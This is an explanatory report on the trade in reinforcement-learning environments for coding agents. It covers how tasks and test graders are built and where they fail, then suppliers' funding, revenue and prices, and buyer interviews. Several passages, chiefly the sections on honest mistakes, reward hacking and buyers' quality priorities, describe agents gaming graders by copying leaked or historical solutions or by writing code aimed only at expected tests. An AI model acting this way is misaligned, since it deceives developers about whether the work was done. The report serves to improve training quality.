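# Commercial suppliers of reinforcement-learning environments for coding agents and their quality control

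## What suppliers sell and how a coding reward can be wrong

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, change them and run commands. A reinforcement-learning environment for such an agent is software in which it practises programming and receives a score for each attempt. The companies that train the most capable models build many of these environments themselves, and since 2025 they have also bought them from outside suppliers. Mechanize, a startup, builds simulated work scenarios, such as debugging an application or refactoring a codebase, and sells them to AI developers, who use the scores as a training signal. Turing, an established data company, sells coding tasks by the thousand. Buyers rarely disclose what they buy, so most public knowledge of these products comes from suppliers' descriptions, open datasets built in the same way, and benchmarks.

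### From attempt to reward

A model trains on a coding task by attempting it repeatedly. In each attempt, or rollout, the model receives an instruction, such as a bug report, and works in a copy of the code until it stops, and a grader then scores the result. The grader is usually a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI, explain that the training procedure then uses the scored attempts to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that successful strategies become more likely. For example, *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi with 32 attempts at each task and a reward of either one or zero for each attempt.

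Suppose 8 of the 32 attempts pass. Training then makes the behaviour in those 8 somewhat more likely and the behaviour in the other 24 somewhat less likely, without identifying which steps mattered. Over thousands of tasks, the steps that help should stand out from those that were there by chance.

The common training method scores each attempt against the average of its group (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*). If all 32 attempts pass, or all 32 fail, their scores are identical and the developer has paid for 32 long runs from which the model learns nothing. Ye and colleagues therefore keep only tasks with both successes and failures. They also point out that a uniform result is not enough to identify its cause. Thirty-two failures may mean that the task is hard or that the instruction left out a requirement, and thirty-two passes may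 mean that the task is easy or that the tests let almost anything through. The result also applies only to one model at one stage of its training. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees remarked that a task that is out of reach today can become useful after some more training.

### What the package contains

Mechanize compares a task to a "take-home assessment for a coding agent". The typical package for such an assessment has five parts:

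- a repository (the project's code and its history), fixed at one commit, which is a saved state of the code, so that every attempt starts from the same files;
- a container, which bundles the operating system, the programming language and the libraries so that the code runs the same way on any machine;
- the instruction, often a bug report or a feature request;
- the tests, with a script that runs them and turns the outcome into a number;
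- a reference solution, a known code change that is supposed to solve the task.

Harbor's *Overview*, the documentation for a public task format, defines a task as a folder with an instruction file, a recipe for building the container, a solution directory and a tests directory. The test script has to write a numerical reward to a fixed place, where the training software reads it. Harbor recommends versioning and maintaining the whole folder like a software package. Commercial deliveries look much the same. Turing's *Delivering 12,000+ SWE-Bench-Style Tasks With Execution-Grounded Validation*, a sales page, describes tasks in more than ten programming languages. Each task combines a real issue from the code-hosting site GitHub, the accepted pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved it, a validated patch and a test harness in a container.

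The model gets the instruction and the repository, but it should not see the tests or the reference solution. Keeping them hidden takes some care because the tests must eventually run on the model's code. *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 account by Prime Intellect, which hosts open training tasks, notes that some public datasets leave grading files readable inside the container. Prime Intellect hides those files and restores them only for scoring.

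The meanings of "environment" and "task" vary. Here, the environment is the software in which the model acts, and the task is the instruction plus the grader. A coding environment often has only one task, because preparing another repository takes fairly little work, whereas a simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds.

Some coding tasks are graded without a test suite. Turing's *Building a hard-tier RL task suite for real-world codebase exploration* describes more than 1,000 tasks in which the agent investigates a repository it cannot modify and then answers a question about it, such as why a reported failure occurs. A weighted grader checks the answer and whether the agent gathered evidence for it, and the package includes a record of a human expert solving the same task. Mechanize combines tests with rubrics applied by a second language model, because tests are reliable but require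 very detailed instructions, while a model grader is flexible but may score the same work differently on different days.

### Two kinds of test and one small bug

The usual design of the tests comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from resolved GitHub issues in 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) defines its two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch a fix that breaks something else. A solution has to pass both sets. *SWE-World* (2026), a method for training coding agents without containers, gives a reward of one if every test in both sets passes and zero otherwise.

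In an invented example, a task involves a small Python library for splitting restaurant bills. Its function `split_amount` takes a total in cents and a number of people, and returns a list of shares. The function rounds each share down, so 1,000 cents split among three people becomes 333, 333 and 333, and one cent is lost. The instruction is to make the shares always add up to the total, with no two shares differing by more than one cent. The reference solution distributes the leftover cents one at a time in a new helper function, `spread_remainder`.

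The fail-to-pass test splits 1,000 cents among three people and checks that the shares add up to 1,000. The original code fails because its shares add up to 999, and the reference solution passes. The pass-to-pass tests check that 900 cents still split into three shares of 300 and that asking for zero people still produces an error message. An attempt that fixes the rounding but removes the error message correctly gets a reward of zero.

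The tests for this task are too weak, though the task looks reasonable. A model could add one cent to the first share whenever the division is not exact. For 1,000 cents the new code returns 334, 333 and 333, and every test passes. But dividing 1,100 cents among three people leaves two cents over, and the code returns 367, 366 and 366, which makes 1,099. A test with 1,100 cents would have caught the bug, but without one the attempt gets a reward of one. This is a false positive, a wrong solution that the grader accepts. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of a later benchmark called SWE-bench Pro, classifies such cases under low-coverage tests.

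Suppose next that the test file imports `spread_remainder`, because the programmer who wrote the reference solution wanted to test that helper directly. The instruction never mentions the name. A model that distributes the cents correctly inside `split_amount`, without a helper, fails because the import raises an error before any check runs. This is a false negative, a correct solution that the grader rejects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one such case, a task from the Python tool pylint whose tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the problem description never mentions. In a scikit-learn task that OpenAI described in 2024, the test required the exact wording of a warning, which the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not see.

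Mining old code changes naturally produces such tests. The developers wrote them to check one particular change, as OpenAI observes in the SWE-bench Pro audit, and had no reason to allow for every other way of doing the job. Running the reference solution does not expose the fault because, as Prime Intellect points out, that solution contains the helper or the exact warning and so is bound to pass its own tests.

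The last fault in the example concerns speed. Suppose one of the pass-to-pass tests requires the function to split 100,000 bills within one second. A correct fix meets that limit on a quiet machine but sometimes misses it on a machine running hundreds of other attempts, so it can get a zero that it would not have got a minute later. Programmers call such a test flaky. Flaky tests produce chance error, which usually works against correct solutions, since a wrong one has normally failed already. But a test for an intermittent bug will also sometimes pass code that still has the bug. Because a solution must pass every test, small instabilities add up. If a suite has 20 tests and each fails at random once in a hundred runs, independently of the others, the grader rejects about 18 of every 100 correct solutions.

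These errors are all called "reward noise", which means any disagreement between the reward and whether the work was done. The term is slightly misleading because it suggests that they all average out. The speed test's errors may, because over many attempts it fails correct code regardless of how the model wrote it. The errors from the import and the missing 1,100-cent test do not, because the same code is wrongly penalized or rewarded on every attempt, and the model can learn the wrong behavior from that pattern.

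### When the fault is not in the tests

A grader can also give a useless score when each test is sensible. Suppose the instruction were changed to "`split_amount` returns wrong results, please fix it", and the tests required the last person on the list to pay the leftover cents. The solver would have no way of knowing this rule unless it was documented in the repository. A task has validity if the instruction and the repository together give enough information to solve it as graded. Because the repository counts, OpenAI gave the software agents in its SWE-bench Pro audit access to each task's code, so that they could tell ordinary ambiguity from missing information.

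In real cases, the task description and the tests often differ in scope. One task that OpenAI examined in its SWE-bench Verified audit came from a pull request in the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate issues. The description covered only one of them but the tests covered all three, so models fixed the issue described and still failed. Mechanize describes a case where the instruction was ambiguous. The model was told to push its work to the main branch and did so in its own copy of the repository, but the grader checked the original and gave a zero.

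The line between a faulty test and an invalid task is not sharp, and `spread_remainder` could be classed as either. Removing the import from the tests would fix it, and so would adding the name to the instruction. Turing says its annotators do the latter, with a hint that gives the file and the function's signature. OpenAI has changed how it classifies tests that check for something the description never requested. It called this fault "wide tests" in February 2026 and "underspecified prompts" by July. Counts of particular fault types are therefore hard to compare between audits, even audits by the same organisation.

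If the container has the wrong version of Python or lacks a library that the tests need, correct code fails and the reward is again a false negative. Rewriting the tests would not fix this. A broken environment is easier to recognise than an over-strict test or a vague instruction, because it usually makes the reference solution fail too, while the other two faults would still let it pass.

### Honest mistakes and reward hacking

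The model that added a single cent in the bill-splitting task was trying to fix the bug, but the tests did not cover its mistake. This differs from reward hacking, in which an agent obtains the reward by exploiting the grader or the environment without doing the intended work. The agent may interfere with its scoring, or it may find an answer that someone left accessible.

False positives and reward hacks can each occur without the other, although Prime Intellect equates them ("The false positive is the reward hack") and reports having seen such behaviour in its own training runs. The one-cent fix is a false positive that involves no exploit. Conversely, if an agent finds a leftover copy of the reference solution and submits it, the grader is right to accept the code, but the model has not done the work that the reward was meant to encourage. Ye and colleagues treat the problems separately,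 probably for this reason. They use one check for material in the container that would let an agent skip the work, and another for tests that accept wrong code or reject correct code.

The remedies also differ. More thorough tests catch the one-cent fix but not a leaked solution, which has to be removed from the container. In principle, the model also learns something different in each case. A weak test reinforces one kind of programming error, while a successful exploit reinforces looking for exploits, which could carry over to tasks with good tests. The distinction can still be hard to draw in individual transcripts. When a model writes code that handles only the cases it expects the tests to try, for instance, the score alone is not enough to tell whether the code is a lazy fix or a hack.

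### The same task as lesson and as exam

Much of the public evidence on faulty coding tasks concerns benchmarks, which developers use to measure models. A benchmark task has the same five parts as a training task. Prime Intellect uses the same format and scoring method for training collections and the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, and Turing offers the same tasks for either purpose. Training appears to be the larger market. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one. Some buyers also collect successful attempts and train a model to imitate them directly, in which case a false positive becomes an example the model learns to copy.

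Training uses the score to update the model, whereas a benchmark only reports it to people. Developers therefore have to keep benchmark tasks out of training, since a model that has trained on them will score higher than its ability warrants. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference solution or specific details of the problem text for some tasks.

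The same defect also has different effects in benchmarks and in training. An impossible task in a benchmark caps every model's score below 100 per cent. In training, it does little beyond wasting computing time if every attempt fails. A weak test may raise a benchmark score only slightly, but in training it repeatedly rewards the same bad fix. A defect rate from a benchmark audit is therefore much better evidence of how often people build faulty tasks than of how much such tasks would damage a model in training.

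Whether the rate carries over to purchased tasks depends partly on where those tasks come from. The 12,000 tasks on Turing's sales page started as public pull requests, as SWE-bench's did, so they can be expected to have the same faults before Turing filters them. At Mechanize, a single engineer devises each task and spends about a week on it, and the company says its rigour in revising graders sets its tasks apart from benchmarks scraped from open-source code. But it also says its engineers have to fix familiar faults in first drafts, where graders can be nondeterministic, unfair, incomplete or wrong.

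## Press reports and company figures: how the trade grew from 2025

The trade in training environments grew out of the sale of human-labelled data and served many of the same customers. To get this data, AI developers paid outside firms to recruit people who wrote example answers, compared a model's outputs or corrected its mistakes. Scale AI was among the largest of these firms. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion.

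The public evidence of the trade's growth since 2025 consists mostly of leaked documents, funding announcements and remarks by chief executives, who have an interest in making their companies look large. It is enough to establish who entered the trade and roughly when, but it is much weaker evidence of how much of the money went to coding.

### From labelled data to environments in 2025

Mechanize started in 2025 with environments as its only product. It trains no models and plans no consumer product for the foreseeable future. Its long-term goal is to make all valuable work in the economy automatable, starting with software engineering. Its investors include Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub.

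In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale, an established data company, for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Several other developers then mostly stopped using Scale. Kourabi and Patel explain that these developers did not want Meta to have access to the data they most wanted. Scale's rivals could now compete for their business.

One of those rivals, Mercor, began in 2023 as an AI recruiting tool and later moved into supplying experts to AI developers. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing TechCrunch, reported that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million in September, and suggested that customers leaving Scale might explain part of the rise. Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than actual sales over the past year. Mercor's figure also includes the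 large share that it pays to its experts.

None of that was necessarily revenue from environments. But Barber and Denain found that Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which had mainly sold human-labelled data, were now selling environments as well. A founder told them that the main attraction of such companies was that "they have the guys". A developer that suddenly needs hundreds of tasks can get them staffed faster through a data company than by hiring. Scale made the same move. Shao (2026) reported in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, an article for Fortune, that Scale wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments. Their share of its revenue could be quite different.

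The best-known figure of the period comes from the technology news site The Information. It reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to Barber and Denain. ForkLog, another news site, gives a weaker version, a rumour that Anthropic might allocate up to $1 billion to building and operating virtual applications. Both versions describe a plan under discussion, and Anthropic may have spent a different amount. If the sum covered building and operating, some of it may also have gone to Anthropic's own staff and machines rather than to suppliers.

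The plan also covered work other than coding. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’* describes developers teaching models to use Salesforce's customer-management software, Zendesk's customer support and Cerner's health records. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030 on environments and payments to human experts combined. These sums are large for a new trade but modest for the buyers. Barber and Denain compare them with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

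By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 companies founded to sell environments. Almost all were at the seed stage, the first round of outside investment, and had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Anthropic was often the first customer. It gave new companies exclusive contracts and sometimes advice on building environments, and Kourabi and Patel think it was working with more than a dozen of them. They suspect that Anthropic wanted many interchangeable suppliers in order to push prices down, with venture capital covering part of the cost.

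Kourabi and Patel believe that, to manage its many small suppliers, Anthropic required most of them to use particular sandbox frameworks, the software that isolates a running environment, and built a platform for dealing with them. They believe OpenAI bought from fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams did the buying and were particularly interested in coding, computer use and machine-learning tasks. If they are right, the industry had no common purchasing process, and a supplier's tasks could face quite different scrutiny depending on who bought them.

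### Funding and acquisitions in 2026

Larger investments followed in 2026. In March, Deeptune, a New York startup that builds copies of workplace software, raised $43 million in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. In Fortune (2026), the company compared its products to flight simulators. An agent practises in an imitation spreadsheet or sales system, where its mistakes have no consequences.

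Mercor bought Deeptune in July for an undisclosed price. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had put his own money into the March round and later said that a purchase was already "the main motivation". Deeptune had recreated hundreds of business applications over two years, and Mercor was one of its customers. Mercor's network of more than five million experts writes the tasks and the programs that check them, and Deeptune provides the software in which the agent works. When he announced the purchase, Foody argued that models could now learn almost any task that someone could define and score clearly, so the shortage was in places to practise.

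Bespoke Labs, which is closer to the coding trade, announced $40 million in funding in the same week, a total that combines a new round with an earlier seed investment. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reports that the company builds simulated firms with large codebases, system logs, support tickets, email and chat threads. In a software task set in such a firm, the agent may have to use a customer's complaint and a week of logs to work out which service is failing before it changes any code.

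Halluminate followed in October with $30 million. It sells environments for financial work, and its public description mentions none for software engineering. Shao reports its chief executive's claims that the company was profitable with nine employees, that four of the five leading American developers of closed models were paying customers, and that annualised revenue had passed the middle of the eight-figure range. That would be around $5 million or more per employee. The chief executive also estimated that the company's environments have to double in complexity roughly every six to eight months to remain useful for training.

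Mercor announced the last and largest round on 10 November, saying it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (CNA, 2026), twice its valuation in October 2025. The investors included Nvidia and funds managed by affiliates of Apollo.

Some investors in these companies work for the companies' customers or potential customers. Bespoke Labs' backers include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as well as Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind. Halluminate's chief executive said that researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had joined its funding round. Such investors may know from their own work which environments are good. They might also favour a supplier in which they own shares, though neither announcement suggests that any of them decides on purchases.

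A funding round is evidence of what investors expect a company to earn, but not of how often its graders reject correct code or accept wrong code. Investors without access to the tasks would find those error rates hard to assess. Revenue is slightly more informative because a dissatisfied developer can stop buying. But when tasks are scarce, developers may keep buying from a supplier whose work they have to repair.

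### Mercor's accounts and what they leave out

Mercor is the supplier with the most detailed public figures, thanks to a leak. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* appeared in July 2026. A Chinese summary of it by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, gives the main numbers:

| Measure | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million |
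| Share of that revenue from developers of foundation models | about 91% |
| Annualised revenue, June 2026 | $2 billion |
| Share of revenue that goes to contractors | about two-thirds |
| Gross margin, 2025 | about 27% |
| Gross margin, second quarter of 2026 | 33% |
| Company forecast of gross margin | 46% in 2027, 56% in 2030 |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work. Mercor's was about a third, which left roughly $200 million of its first-half revenue to pay for its own staff, software and other expenses. The forecast depends on that share rising steeply, and 茄子 reports that the company expects scale and a different mix of business to raise it. Environments might contribute, since a supplier can sell the same software more than once but must pay experts for every hour they work. This is an inference, as the reported forecast does not break down the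 expected improvement.

The summary's description of the $614 million as a 70 per cent rise on a year earlier is probably wrong. It would put first-half revenue in 2025 at about $360 million, but even half a year at the annualised rate of September 2025, a little over $450 million, would have brought in only about $225 million. The 70 per cent makes more sense as a comparison with the whole of 2025, which the summary says the half-year figure exceeded.

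The documents confirm that Mercor depends heavily on a few large customers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The company expects startups and large corporations to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and the developers' share to fall below a third by 2030. A security breach in the spring had already shown the risk of relying on so few buyers. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that a group called Lapsus$ claimed on 30 March to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Meta paused its contracts within days, reportedly because the theft might have exposed how developers build their models, and according to 茄子 it had still not resumed work with Mercor in July. Mercor's annualised revenue nevertheless doubled in the first half of the year, so the company could evidently withstand the loss of one major buyer, though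 a startup with only two would be more vulnerable.

Mercor's $614 million covers everything it sold in the half-year, including experts' ratings of model answers, written grading criteria and model evaluations. It includes nothing from Deeptune under Mercor's ownership, because the half-year ended nine days before the purchase. Kourabi and Patel's estimate that Surge earns close to $1 billion a year also covers more than coding environments. Halluminate comes closer to selling only environments, but they are for finance. None of these reports gives separate revenue for coding environments, so a total based on them would mostly measure other sales.

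Market forecasts are even less useful here. Fortune repeated a ResearchAndMarkets forecast that the "global reinforcement learning market" would grow from about $11.6 billion in 2025 to more than $90 billion by 2034. That category includes tools as well as environments, and its 2025 value is over ten times what Anthropic, an aggressive buyer, had reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year.

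### Specialists, contractor pools, platforms and hubs

The sellers differ mainly in who builds the tasks and who may use them afterwards. Developers' in-house teams are included here for comparison.

| Kind of organisation | Examples | What it provides | Coding work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist startup | Mechanize, Bespoke Labs, Halluminate | Environments from a small staff, for a few large developers | The main business of Mechanize; part of Bespoke Labs' simulated firms; not Halluminate's field |
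| Data company with a contractor pool | Mercor, Surge, Turing, Handshake, Scale | Recruitment and supervision of many outside experts | Turing sells coding tasks in bulk; Mercor reportedly sells software-engineering environments |
| Tool platform | HUD | Software for turning an existing program into an environment | Depends on the program |
| Open hub | Prime Intellect's Environments Hub | A public collection that others can use and extend | Open coding tasks and benchmarks |
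| In-house team | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Cursor | Environments for the developer's own models | Probably substantial, but unpublished |

These categories overlap, and Mercor now belongs in two because it bought Deeptune. Outside descriptions can also be incomplete. Kourabi and Patel cite Turing as a company that focuses on imitation websites and Mechanize as one that focuses on software engineering, but Turing also sells coding tasks on a large scale.

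HUD sells tools for making environments. According to Kourabi and Patel, the tools put a piece of software, such as a browser or a game, in a container and add a layer that translates the agent's commands into actions. If the agent issues a command to click at a certain point, the layer performs the click and returns what the screen then shows. The tools also record every step, which helps customers find out why an attempt failed. Whoever writes the task still has to make sure the success criteria are correct.

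Prime Intellect's Environments Hub is an open alternative to exclusive contracts. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, the company's Will Brown describes a community platform like GitHub, where people share environments and build on each other's examples. It is meant for companies outside the small circle of large developers, and Prime Intellect earns money by providing them with computing and training tools. It has also offered bounties for environments it wants. Only the seller and its customer can find faults in a secret environment. Anyone can inspect an open one and report a faulty test, but it is unclear how many people do.

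AI developers appear to be building more environments in-house while the outside trade also grows. A founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". A developer that builds its own environments avoids the supplier's margin and keeps its training priorities confidential, and in fields such as AI research its own staff may be the best experts available. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, can also turn its users' activity into training tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI was building a human-data team to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and that xAI had recruited its own tutors from the start.

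The fraction of frontier models' coding training tasks that comes from suppliers is therefore unknown. Developers can also obtain tasks from public code without a supplier. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to the same analysis.

### Where the code comes from

Coding environments were most in demand when Kourabi and Patel wrote, and each needs a codebase. Turing uses public pull requests, while Mechanize's engineers devise their tasks individually. Few public pull requests become usable tasks. SWE-rebench, an open collection of Python tasks, started with about 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 repositories. Filtering removed changes that lacked a clear description or tests, and then those whose tests did not behave as expected before and after the fix. That left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original pull requests.

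Another method is to create the bugs. SWE-smith, a research project that Kourabi and Patel also describe, installs a working repository and adds bugs to it, for instance by asking a language model to introduce a subtle error or by automatically removing a loop. It keeps a bug if at least one existing test then fails. One repository can produce many tasks this way, though artificial bugs may not resemble programmers' mistakes.

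Suppliers can also buy private code. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports that data vendors spend "huge amounts of money" on companies' GitHub repositories. A private repository's history contains the bugs that a company's engineers found and their fixes, which can be used to build the same kind of task that Turing builds from public projects. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct startups specifically for their private repositories. This is plausible, since a failed company's code may have little other value, but they name no such acquisition. They add that an owner of private code could both mine its history and insert artificial bugs.

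In OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Verified, models could reproduce solutions they had probably seen in training. Private code is attractive because a model is much less likely to have seen a company's fixes. But the company's engineers, like the developers of public projects, wrote their tests to check their own changes. Tasks built from private code can still have overly strict tests and incomplete instructions.

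### Sales to Chinese developers

American suppliers also sell to Chinese developers. A Forbes investigation, summarised in Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, linked Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing to Chinese groups including Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance. Some of the contracts were for "off-the-shelf" datasets, which a supplier can sell to several customers at a high margin.

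Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers all kinds of data services, and Forbes gave no separate amount for environments. ChinaTalk says only that "a chunk" of the data takes that form.

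The evidence on coding environments is narrower. In November 2026 ChinaTalk reported that data it had seen showed Mercor selling software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting a purchase arrangement between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not identify the product. In all, ChinaTalk linked nine American companies to Chinese developers, but the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied. EconoTimes rightly warns against assuming that all nine sold environments.

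A guide Mercor published in September shows that the company prepares training tasks for a Chinese model. According to EconoTimes, Mercor's specialists wrote 1,928 tasks for further training of a version of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and the model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent. The guide does not mention any purchase by Alibaba. The result is better evidence of quality than a funding round because it measures a change in a model, but Mercor ran the test and chose to publish the result.

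Kourabi and Patel of SemiAnalysis think that Surge sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a "huge part" in improving the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They infer this largely from which skills improved, such as making slides and spreadsheets, but other training data could have improved the same skills.

Suppliers vary widely in how much they depend on Chinese buyers. These buyers accounted for about 2 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or at most about $12 million, given its total for the half-year. They brought AfterQuery at least $50 million in recurring revenue, according to a Forbes figure repeated in Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). ChinaTalk puts their share at half of AfterQuery's $100 million. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data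 Grows* that Mercor plans an office in Asia and is seeking Chinese model developers as clients. Chinese investors are trying to establish cheaper domestic suppliers, according to Kourabi and Patel.

Sales to Chinese developers have become a national security issue in Washington. Townhall describes a campaign by Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a free-market group, for targeted restrictions on them. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers have reportedly bought exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they assume those products are good data and want to avoid spending time and computing power on bad environments. Developers can pay extra for exclusive contracts, which prevent a supplier from reselling the product but not from applying what it learned while building it.

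The first buyer's purchase serves as a quality check for the second buyer only if the first buyer, an American developer, examined the tasks carefully and the supplier passes on the corrected version. If the first buyer missed a weak test, both companies may train their models on it.

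## Interviews and first-hand accounts: prices, contracts and complaints

In early 2026, Barber and Denain collected the widest set of answers from buyers and suppliers on whether buyers check tasks carefully before training on them. They spoke to nine people at suppliers and model developers and got written answers from nine more. The developers ranged from the largest companies to "neolabs", the trade's name for newer and smaller ones. The published quotations are anonymous.

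Interviews are a good source on prices, because people who sign contracts know what they pay, but a poor source on how many tasks are faulty. No interviewee gave a count of faulty tasks, and eighteen people are a small sample. Suppliers also like to appear careful, and a buyer probably remembers an environment that ruined a training run better than ten that worked. The interviews do show which faults people in the trade worry about and why.

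### What buyers pay

Several interviewees said that tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each. One founder had mostly seen prices in that range but said that $20,000 "would be rare but possible". The $20,000 figure was for especially complex software-engineering tasks. Kourabi and Patel also give a price for simple website copies, which developers use to train agents to click and type.

| What the buyer pays for | Reported price | Source |
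|---|---|---|
| A supplier's contract | Often six to seven figures per quarter | Barber and Denain |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Two founders, independently, to Barber and Denain |

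A researcher at a neolab had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. A $400,000 contract spent entirely on tasks would buy 200 at $2,000 each or 2,000 at $200 each. At $200, a supplier can afford at most a few hours of skilled work per task, so it has to rely on existing code changes and automation. A Mechanize task takes roughly a week of a software engineer's time, which usually costs well over $2,000 in the United States, so tasks made that way probably cost more than the usual range.

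The price of a task may also be the smaller part of the buyer's bill. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize that a developer spends around $2,400 on computing for each task during training. That is twelve times the price of a $200 task, and if the task is faulty the developer may lose both sums. Mechanize has an interest in this argument because it sells expensive tasks. The computing cost also depends heavily on how long each attempt runs and how many attempts the developer makes. Kourabi and Patel call the cost of attempting a coding task 64 times trivial, but they are comparing it with a laboratory experiment in biology. Mechanize's figure would be about $38 per attempt over 64 attempts, so the two accounts may not differ much.

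Chinese prices are similar. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an investigation by the technology outlet Silicon Star, reports that developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $430 at seven yuan to the dollar) for one record of a user's behaviour in an application. A record of complex office work with every step included can cost about 10,000 yuan ($1,400). These prices are not for coding tasks, but they suggest that the range of $200 to $2,000 is not limited to the Americans whom Barber and Denain interviewed. According to Huxiu, suppliers base their quotes largely on what an expert normally earns and how long the work takes, and the price may also have to cover building the environment and checking for errors.

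### Exclusive contracts and what happens after delivery

An exclusive sale at four to five times the ordinary price is attractive to a supplier that expects only two or three customers. A supplier with six customers might earn more from the off-the-shelf datasets that Forbes BiH describes. Most startups in Kourabi and Patel's count had one to three customers, which may partly explain why exclusive contracts were so common. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told Silicon Star that his company designs some datasets with a developer for that developer's exclusive use. It delivers others to several buyers, who share the cost of the experts, software and review. A supplier can therefore, in principle, afford to check a shared dataset more thoroughly.

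Buyers may keep using an environment long after they have paid for it. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies for ChatGPT Agent, which at $20,000 each would have cost several million dollars. OpenAI paid for each copy once and could reuse it for later models. Developers also keep records of earlier attempts and use them in other stages of training. If a grader rewarded a bad attempt, the record could end up in a later model's training data even after someone had repaired the grader.

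A supplier may never find out whether customers use its environments for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for imitation. When Barber and Denain asked one founder, the founder said this "would be pretty hard to answer". Another founder believed that developers behind the leaders preferred imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. The intended use affects what counts as a good task, since a task that the model solves on every attempt is useless for reinforcement learning but can still supply examples to imitate. A supplier that does not know the use cannot tell whether such a task would suit its customer.

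Purchasing arrangements also differ among Chinese developers. A data seller told Silicon Star that DeepSeek had created a job dedicated to buying data, that MiniMax had only recently begun to build a purchasing process, and that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, rarely bought from outside. The claim about Moonshot is hard to reconcile with Kourabi and Patel's belief that environments from Surge played a huge part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot may have changed its practice between the two accounts, or one account may be wrong, and neither provides a contract or an invoice as evidence.

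### Why resistance to reward hacking comes first

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. A neolab researcher said a coding agent can cheat by looking up the solution online or by finding it among the other versions of the code stored in the repository, and called preventing this "the minimum". For example, if the supplier of the bill-splitting task sets the code back to the version with the rounding bug but leaves later versions in the project's history, the agent can copy `spread_remainder` from one of them.

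The priority makes sense because training reinforces a successful exploit, whereas an impossible task mostly wastes computing time. If the supplier forgot to remove later versions of the code from a thousand repositories, the same exploit works in all of them. Another interviewee said that a high reward has to mean the model actually solved the task.

Reward hacks were the interviewees' top concern, even though Barber and Denain report that models had become better at avoiding them over the previous year. They are not necessarily the most common fault. Interviewees may fear them because they do more damage than an over-strict test, or because they are harder to notice. Interviewees also wanted tasks of suitable difficulty, and one founder was wary of tasks that the model never solved, unless a person had solved them blind. They said much less about correct solutions that fail for other reasons,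 such as a test that requires a particular function name.

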